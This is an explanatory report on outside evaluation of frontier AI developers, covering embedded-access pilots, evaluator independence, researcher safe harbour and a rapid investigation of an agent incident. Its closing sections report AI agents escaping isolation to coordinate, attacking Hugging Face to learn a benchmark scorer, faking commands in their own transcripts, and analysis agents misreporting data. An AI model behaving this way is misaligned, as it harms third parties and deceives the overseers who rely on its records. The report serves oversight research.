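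Before the testing period starts, the evaluator should repeat a test whose result the developer already has, because an hour on this check can prevent days of useless runs. If the developer measured 70 correct answers out of 100 and the evaluator gets 50 from the same checkpoint, something in the setup is probably wrong, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

A liaison at the developer handles problems and passes questions to the right engineer. The liaison should be available when the evaluator works, including at weekends if the evaluation period is short, and needs enough authority to raise a request limit without a meeting.

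Evaluators who find something unexpected often need access that nobody planned for. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one procedure for requesting it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish its requests and identify the ones OpenAI declined. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend that developers grant every request unless they have a specific reason not to. Either procedure needs a deadline for answering requests, because a week's wait would take up a sixth of Transluce's six-week pilot.

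When the work ends, the developer cancels keys, closes accounts and takes back its laptops. But it should keep the tested checkpoint so that the evaluator can return to check a disputed result or a fix. Otherwise, nobody can repeat the test once a newer version has replaced the model.

### Common faults and their effects

A reader of an evaluation report can often recognise a poor setup from the results.

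| Fault | How it shows in the results | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint arrives late | Few runs per task, wide margins of error and heavy reliance on the developer's own figures | Compare the number of completed runs with the plan |
| The request limit is too low | Long tasks are missing or end early | Count timeouts separately from failures |
| A filter is still on | Refusals and empty answers that look like ignorance | Read a sample of the failed answers |
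| Documentation is missing | Lower scores than the developer measured, often because of wrong tool settings | Repeat a test with a known result |
| The developer changes the checkpoint during the test | Scores shift from one day to the next although the test is the same | Ask the same few questions every morning |
| The evaluator gets only a summary of the chain of thought | No signs of deception or test awareness, though the full text may contain some | Ask the developer for the raw text |

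A low request limit can bias a score in either direction. If the evaluator counts interrupted runs as failures, the model looks weaker than it is. Leaving those runs out makes the model look stronger than it is, because the remaining tasks are mostly short and easy.

Most of the other faults make a model seem less capable or better behaved than it is. A developer under pressure to launch has little reason to question such a result, so the evaluator should check the setup especially carefully when results are reassuring. Charnock and colleagues point out that better access can also correct the opposite error, because an evaluator with more time and context is less likely to exaggerate a danger.

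### Working inside the company

To test the claim about the company's monitoring, an evaluator has to see the systems and people around the model, because access to a checkpoint, however deep, isn't enough. Charnock and colleagues say that embedded evaluators should have access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. This covers infrastructure such as training environments and monitoring systems, documents such as incident reports, and staff, including through meetings and messaging channels.

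In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR and Redwood carried out an exercise of similar size at OpenAI in the summer, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Both companies have since made broader arrangements.

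Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions, those in the middle tier get more information, and only METR is in the highest tier so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

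**OpenAI** announced four pilots on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators. Each has a different task:

- Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its trained models behave as intended.
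- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. A further assessment will cover the company's monitoring, but its scope was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

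Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists many of the restrictions on these pilots. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' announcements confirm several of the article's points.

| Arrangement | Systems and information | Duration | Headcount | Contact with employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier: SecureBio | Material for a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Reuters |
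| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than in the lowest tier | Not stated | No evaluator named | Not stated | Reuters |
| Anthropic, highest tier: METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | From October 2026, no end date stated | 6 | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Reuters, UA.News |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Relevant code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | 4 months | 6 | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Apollo Research, UA.News |
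| OpenAI: Transluce | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | 6 weeks from early December 2026 | Not stated | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Transluce, Mother Jones |
| OpenAI: METR | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records from one training run | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mowshowitz |
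| OpenAI: Goodfire | "Deep access" to models and systems, with Goodfire's own analysis software | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Mother Jones, Mowshowitz |

The companies' publication terms differ as well, as do the rules on payment and conflicts of interest.

### Is the access "employee-like"?

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close. The six researchers have the same laptops, desks and systems as employees in comparable jobs, and there is apparently no approved list limiting which staff they can talk to. Reports differ on whether anything is closed to them. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. UA.News described these as categories that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications, which would allow METR to see them. The difference matters particularly for architecture, because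 an evaluator who can't see how a new model works may not realise that an existing monitoring method no longer works on it.

METR has already published results from deep access at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must largely trust METR's judgement. Access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other data nevertheless let METR disagree with the company on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

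OpenAI's pilots fall short of employee-like access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, although it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger September pledge, and he suspects the company is retreating from that pledge.

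Much of the criticism concerns contact with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thinks conversations with employees show evaluators what they are missing.

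OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for giving evaluators statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on such assurances, wrote that OpenAI was giving evaluators access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

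Ahmad has a point, because some of the claims don't require general access to the company. Apollo's pilot is meant to test four:

1. Training did not encourage models to work against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while employees used them.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, someone could detect this.

Apollo could examine the claim about training quite well with the reward records and checkpoints it will receive, and it would gain little from employees' messages. Messages would be more useful for the claim about internal use, because monitoring records include only what the monitors flagged. If an engineer saw an agent do something strange and mentioned it to a colleague on Slack, Apollo might never find out. The people most likely to know of such a case may not be on OpenAI's list, and Apollo can suggest only people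 it already knows of.

OpenAI could fix much of this without giving the evaluators access to every conversation. It could let them read the channels where staff report problems with models, and choose some interviewees at random from the teams that use AI agents most. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would also help employees speak openly. OpenAI could still require evaluators not to disclose unrelated secrets.

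Time and headcount limit what embedded evaluators can do even with full access. If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they have 24 person-months, or six for each claim. METR's researcher had less than one month for part of one monitoring system at Anthropic, so Apollo's pilot has considerably more working time, but it also covers far more ground. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests. Krell hasn't seen the arrangement at work, but his concern is reasonable. AI agents can help with the reading, though the evaluators who used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack found the agents' work unreliable.

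Evaluators who work for a fixed period also can't assess changes made after they leave. Apollo will leave after four months and Transluce after six weeks, and OpenAI may change its monitoring a week later. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't yet feasible, they suggest repeated visits, with evaluators able to adjust the length of each to what they find. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

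## Keeping evaluators independent

An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices depends on the company for a login, a desk and the next invitation. The company can use any of these to influence a report without openly asking for anything. "Independent" is too vague to check, but readers of an evaluation can often find out who selected the evaluator, who paid, who set the question, who controlled the report, who could end the access, and where the evaluator may work next.

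### Where pressure comes from

A developer that selects its own evaluators can stop inviting those who write harsh reports, and the other evaluators will notice. The best remedy is to have someone else choose the evaluators. Failing that, the contract can limit the developer's grounds for rejecting individuals. For example, OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part in its pilot, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

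Financial pressure on evaluators comes more often from relying on one customer than from anything as crude as a bonus for good results. If a group of ten people gets 60% of its income from one developer, six of them could lose their jobs if that contract ends. A fixed fee paid in advance helps, as does a cap on the share of income from any one company. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access and computing credits. The thief who stole METR's key in March used about $600,000 of free credits. Few nonprofits could pay for that much computing themselves, so it is reasonable to accept credits, but a report should state their value.

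A developer can also get a reassuring report by asking a narrow question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and that METR stated its summary did not assess alignment. A hurried reader might take the summary as general approval. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice at a workshop reported by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Evaluators need the right to add questions and to list those they could not pursue. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR is free to set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

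A developer's control over the evaluator's report ranges from a veto to friendly suggestions about tone. It is harder to tell whether suggestions compromise the evaluator's independence, because the evaluator may have good reasons to accept them. A contract can let the developer correct errors and remove specified secrets by a deadline, and leave everything else to the evaluator.

A developer's power to end access affects even evaluators who take no money. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged this after investigating the Hugging Face attack. They edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, Reuters reported, but said that apart from redactions the report lost nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting,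 editing and redacting. A fixed term would protect the current evaluation if the developer could end it early only for a stated cause, such as a security breach, but no contract can guarantee that the evaluator will be invited back.

An evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer or owns its shares has a reason to please it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators will come from AI companies and often can't sell their shares for some time. A cooling-off period can reduce the temptation. Under America's Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A similar one-year bar would be hard on AI evaluators, since developers are among the few employers in the field, so it makes most sense for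 the people who lead an assessment or write its conclusions.

Whole organisations can have similar prospects. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a common standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI.

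Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps:

- The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- The rules are soft on ties to family, friends and colleagues.
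- Nothing stops a developer from using future access as leverage.
- An evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

In one example, a man gives his sister his shares in their AI company, leaves, and founds an evaluation group. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the group. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up.

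Some of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator can disclose a job offer in one sentence, and a donor can list its investments. Refusing all money connected with the AI industry would be much harder, given that Bak-Coleman himself finds that the forum's members have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires and their foundations. No rule that binds only evaluators can remove the leverage developers have from controlling future access.

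The AI Evaluator Forum's public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also makes demands of developers. It appeared on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, with more than 100 signatories. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They say no frontier company should own or govern the evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to say where they disagree with each other or with company staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They also call for broad access and protection from retaliation,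 according to Reuters.

The ban on contingent payment still allows a developer to pay an ordinary fee, evidently because the signatories did not want to exclude every evaluator that lacks donors. The unusual condition on disagreement is valuable because a developer could otherwise publicise whichever evaluator was least worried.

### The negotiations of October 2026

Amodei's public position was close to the letter's demand for editorial control, and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over publications as recently as 5 October.

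The companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings, said a company's most valuable secrets can also be evidence about a model's risks. Details of a model's training, for instance, might explain why it deceives people. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

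One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic disputed part of the account. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said it would redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

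The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check what either company asked for on 5 October. But Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI could still have considerable control despite its denial, because a company that decides what is confidential can remove the evidence and leave the surrounding text. Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know, even if no one says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

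### What the contracts allow

Anthropic announced its three tiers on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company and METR set in advance which categories of redaction would be permitted. OpenAI followed in November with separate terms for each of four evaluators. OpenAI says all four can publish after it redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026), an NPR story.

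| Arrangement | Approval before publication | Permitted redactions | Right to describe redactions | Payment by the developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier: SecureBio | Required | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Reuters |
| Anthropic, middle tier | Not required | Allowed, limits not stated | Evaluator can challenge them publicly | Not stated | Reuters |
| Anthropic, highest tier: METR | Not required, and no veto over findings | Narrow categories fixed in advance | METR can challenge them publicly without revealing the content | None | Reuters, Clubic, METR |
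| Anthropic: Accenture's Faculty | Undecided in September | Undecided in September | Undecided in September | Yes | Reuters, Tom's Guide |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Not stated, but OpenAI must attest to some evidence from staff | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions | Not stated | Mowshowitz |
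| OpenAI: Transluce | Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus a ban on results from internal-only models | Transluce can say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | None, but OpenAI pays for computing, devices and workspace | Transluce |
| OpenAI: METR | Not stated | Confidential information | Not stated | None | Boise State Public Radio, METR |
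| OpenAI: Goodfire | Not stated | Confidential information | Not stated | Not stated | Boise State Public Radio |

Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each evaluator. These differences can determine whether the public learns about a problem. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model has been hiding errors from its monitors. At Anthropic, METR could publish the finding, and Anthropic could remove only details in the agreed categories. At OpenAI, Transluce could not publish it, because its agreement prohibits publishing results on internal-only models. Transluce would report the finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report.

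**OpenAI's attestation rule** could affect Apollo in the same situation. If Apollo learned of the problem from an employee, it could publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since people misremember things and an engineer's casual remark is weak evidence. But Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard to get an attestation, and if the employee's team is small, OpenAI might easily guess who said it. Having an independent person interview the employee privately and confirm the information would avoid this.

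OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have improved during 2026. In June, its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT‑5.6 Sol. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, they gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to Reuters. Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

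An outsider can also check whether redactions are fair. In 2025 METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's pilot risk report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. But companies can leave evidence out of a report altogether. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that a later Anthropic report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. A reviewer's contract should cover such omissions as well as redactions.

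Besides ruling out equity, Anthropic wants evaluators that don't depend on it financially or operationally, while OpenAI has said that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. Neither company seems to have announced a cooling-off period. The ban on simultaneous work that Reuters described would protect secrets rather than prevent conflicts of interest, and it could leave a small evaluator dependent on a single developer. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an alternative. Clubic reports that the embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, which lets the organisation keep working elsewhere. Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

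### Accenture as evaluator and partner

Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the evaluators' letter appeared. The two companies had been running a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide pointed out, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging report from Faculty could hurt its own sales. This looks like the "significant commercial business" that the letter rules out.

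Anthropic defends its arrangement with Accenture mainly on grounds of urgency. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". Accenture can also supply far more people than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff.

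Accenture also does not depend on Anthropic to survive. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Even if Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture, the payments would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

A client's small share of a firm's revenue does not guarantee the firm's independence. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. But the partners who handled Enron's account depended on it much more than the firm did, and the same may be true of the Accenture managers responsible for Anthropic. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from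 selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

A nonprofit evaluator can still have conflicts of interest. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Personal ties can bias people, but METR does not earn more when Anthropic sells more. Accenture could reduce its conflict by separating Faculty's evaluators, budget and bonuses from the joint business group. But as long as both parts belong to one company, Anthropic would do better to have another evaluator handle the questions that most affect its sales.

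### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that the company has said it remains committed to embedding external assessors.

Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio. His job therefore included some communication with outsiders. He has since described Altman's promise of employee-like access as an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

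The two accounts may partly describe the same events. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved could be both helping the evaluation and breaking a confidentiality rule. Developers have good reason to act against staff who pass on secrets, and may be unable to publish their evidence without revealing more secrets. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule or punished people for being candid.

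Even a justified dismissal can frighten other staff. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but if he is right, employees may tell evaluators less, and the evaluators won't know what they are missing.

Existing whistleblower protections do not help outside evaluators much. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy lacked detail on specific protections, and that its reporting channels ran through the legal team that would also defend the company. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it does not protect outside evaluators.

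OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by listing in writing what employees may discuss with each evaluator. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for truthful answers within those limits, and let an outside person review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator.

### Evidence on payment and selection

No experiment has tested whether payment or selection biases AI evaluators, but other fields have good evidence. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared both agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until 1974, when S&P also began charging companies. Its ratings then rose to match Moody's.

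The best test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for them:

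1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

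Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. But the experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

AI evaluators are probably less biased than Gujarat's auditors were. Many work for nonprofits whose mission is to find dangers, and their reputations depend on finding them. But their reports involve more judgement than a smoke reading does, so biased wording or emphasis is harder to prove than a false number.

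### What would work with few evaluators

A central fund would be the easiest of these changes to copy. Anthropic already says it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each paid $10 million a year, the fund would receive $60 million a year, enough to pay about 170 researchers at the midpoint of METR's advertised salaries, before other costs. Payments should be compulsory or fixed for several years, so that a company can't withdraw its money after a bad report.

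Random assignment is harder because evaluators are not interchangeable. Of a dozen organisations, perhaps three can run a serious biology evaluation. If one is fully booked and another has a commercial tie to the developer, only one is left. The fund could instead choose the evaluator itself, or offer three names where possible and let the developer reject one with written reasons. It could also choose some members of a larger team at random, for instance by drawing two virologists from a list of ten.

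The fund would also gain power over a small field. An evaluator might have to close if the fund stopped choosing it, just as it might after losing a large customer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, AFP reported. Fixed terms for the fund's directors and published reasons for each choice would help limit this power, and evaluators should remain free to seek other donors.

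Rechecking may be the most useful part of the Gujarat design, because it needs only a few extra experts. A second group could rescore 50 of an evaluator's 500 transcripts, or rerun some tests on the same checkpoint if the developer has kept it. If the fund rechecked one report in five at random and always recognised a distorted one, an evaluator who distorted five reports would have a 67% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). But rechecking would catch false scores much more reliably than tactful omissions, so the second group should also see the developer's comments on the draft and the changes that followed.

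Gujarat's factories had to accept the audits, whereas AI developers mostly admit evaluators voluntarily. A developer that dislikes the fund's choice can refuse to admit any evaluator, and a voluntary scheme could do little more than publicise the refusal.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some researchers evaluate models without the developer's consent. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models from China with "no company involvement", which was possible because the developers had published the weights. For a closed model, an uninvited researcher can use only the public product, whose terms of service often forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. The company can close the researcher's account or sue. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its software could reproduce scenes from films.

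In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit the company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, and independent reviewers could vouch for researchers or hear appeals. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

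American law protects these researchers only partly. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people with computer crimes for good-faith security research. That policy fits searches for security flaws better than studies of bias or deception, and it does not prevent private lawsuits. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for research into AI trustworthiness, partly because copyright law was not the source of account bans and similar barriers.

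Developers worry that an attacker could claim to be a researcher, and they often can't tell the two apart from their requests alone. They could ask researchers to register beforehand, keep dangerous answers private and report flaws to the developer first. Researchers could then publish after a fixed period, such as the 90 days common in software security, whether or not the developer had fixed the problem. A developer could reasonably exclude biological weapons testing from these terms and leave it to vetted evaluators. But a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, or invents more facts in Farsi than in English, needs little more than an account that the developer won't close.

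## Bringing evaluators in within days

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and METR agreed on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and three evaluators started work at OpenAI's offices at 6:30 that evening. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work almost day by day. The evaluators learned a lot in a short time, but would have missed much of it if they had stopped when OpenAI first planned.

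The agents had been attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The attack ended on 13 July.

### Who investigated, and what

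Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them on a contract with METR. They mention no open call or other candidates in their account. OpenAI already knew METR, which had evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol in June and included OpenAI in its risk assessment that spring. A direct invitation was probably the only way to start so quickly. It also meant that METR was investigating a model it had assessed a month earlier, although about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and only about 5% on GPT‑5.6 Sol.

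The team also had a list of questions ready. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating why AI agents misbehave. Six of the seven questions OpenAI and METR agreed on closely resemble ones in the proposal, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

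The agreement excluded some of the most important matters. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes, or to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards from May and went on breaking into its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

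### How two days became six

OpenAI had planned for two days on site. It invited the investigators back twice, each time after they had pointed out gaps in their data.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Share of the agents' activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | About 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate | A clearer picture of how the agents reasoned, with a warning that most of their activity was missing |
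| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Slightly over 90% | A history of the agents' main projects, and the discovery that some had faked parts of their transcripts |

The full record of the agents' message board, about 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day of the first visit. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would have taken much longer.

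The investigators then checked how complete their transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and reached its estimate of 30%. It collected the missing transcripts and invited the team back. When the investigators repeated the check on the larger set of transcripts, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent.

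The additional data changed the findings. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked commands, appearing to run one command while actually running another. The known fakes were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They learned of the faking only on the third visit, so a report based on the first two would have overstated how trustworthy the transcripts were.

The team submitted its expanded draft on 19 August, revised it after comments from OpenAI, and received the final redactions on 24 August. Both organisations published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. OpenAI made a real effort to supply the data, but the investigators had no right to the extra visits. With a less cooperative developer, they would have had to publish after two days.

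### Too much to read

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. They used GPT‑5.6 Sol, whose hacking filters hindered the analysis until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, the team's 12 full searches for particular kinds of behaviour would come to 78 billion tokens. At the original limit, this would take at least 32 hours, most of a two-day visit even if the team worked through the night. At the highest limit, it would take a little over three hours.

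The analysis agents saved time but made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for a while. One left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one of the attackers submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make the deception clear. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check.

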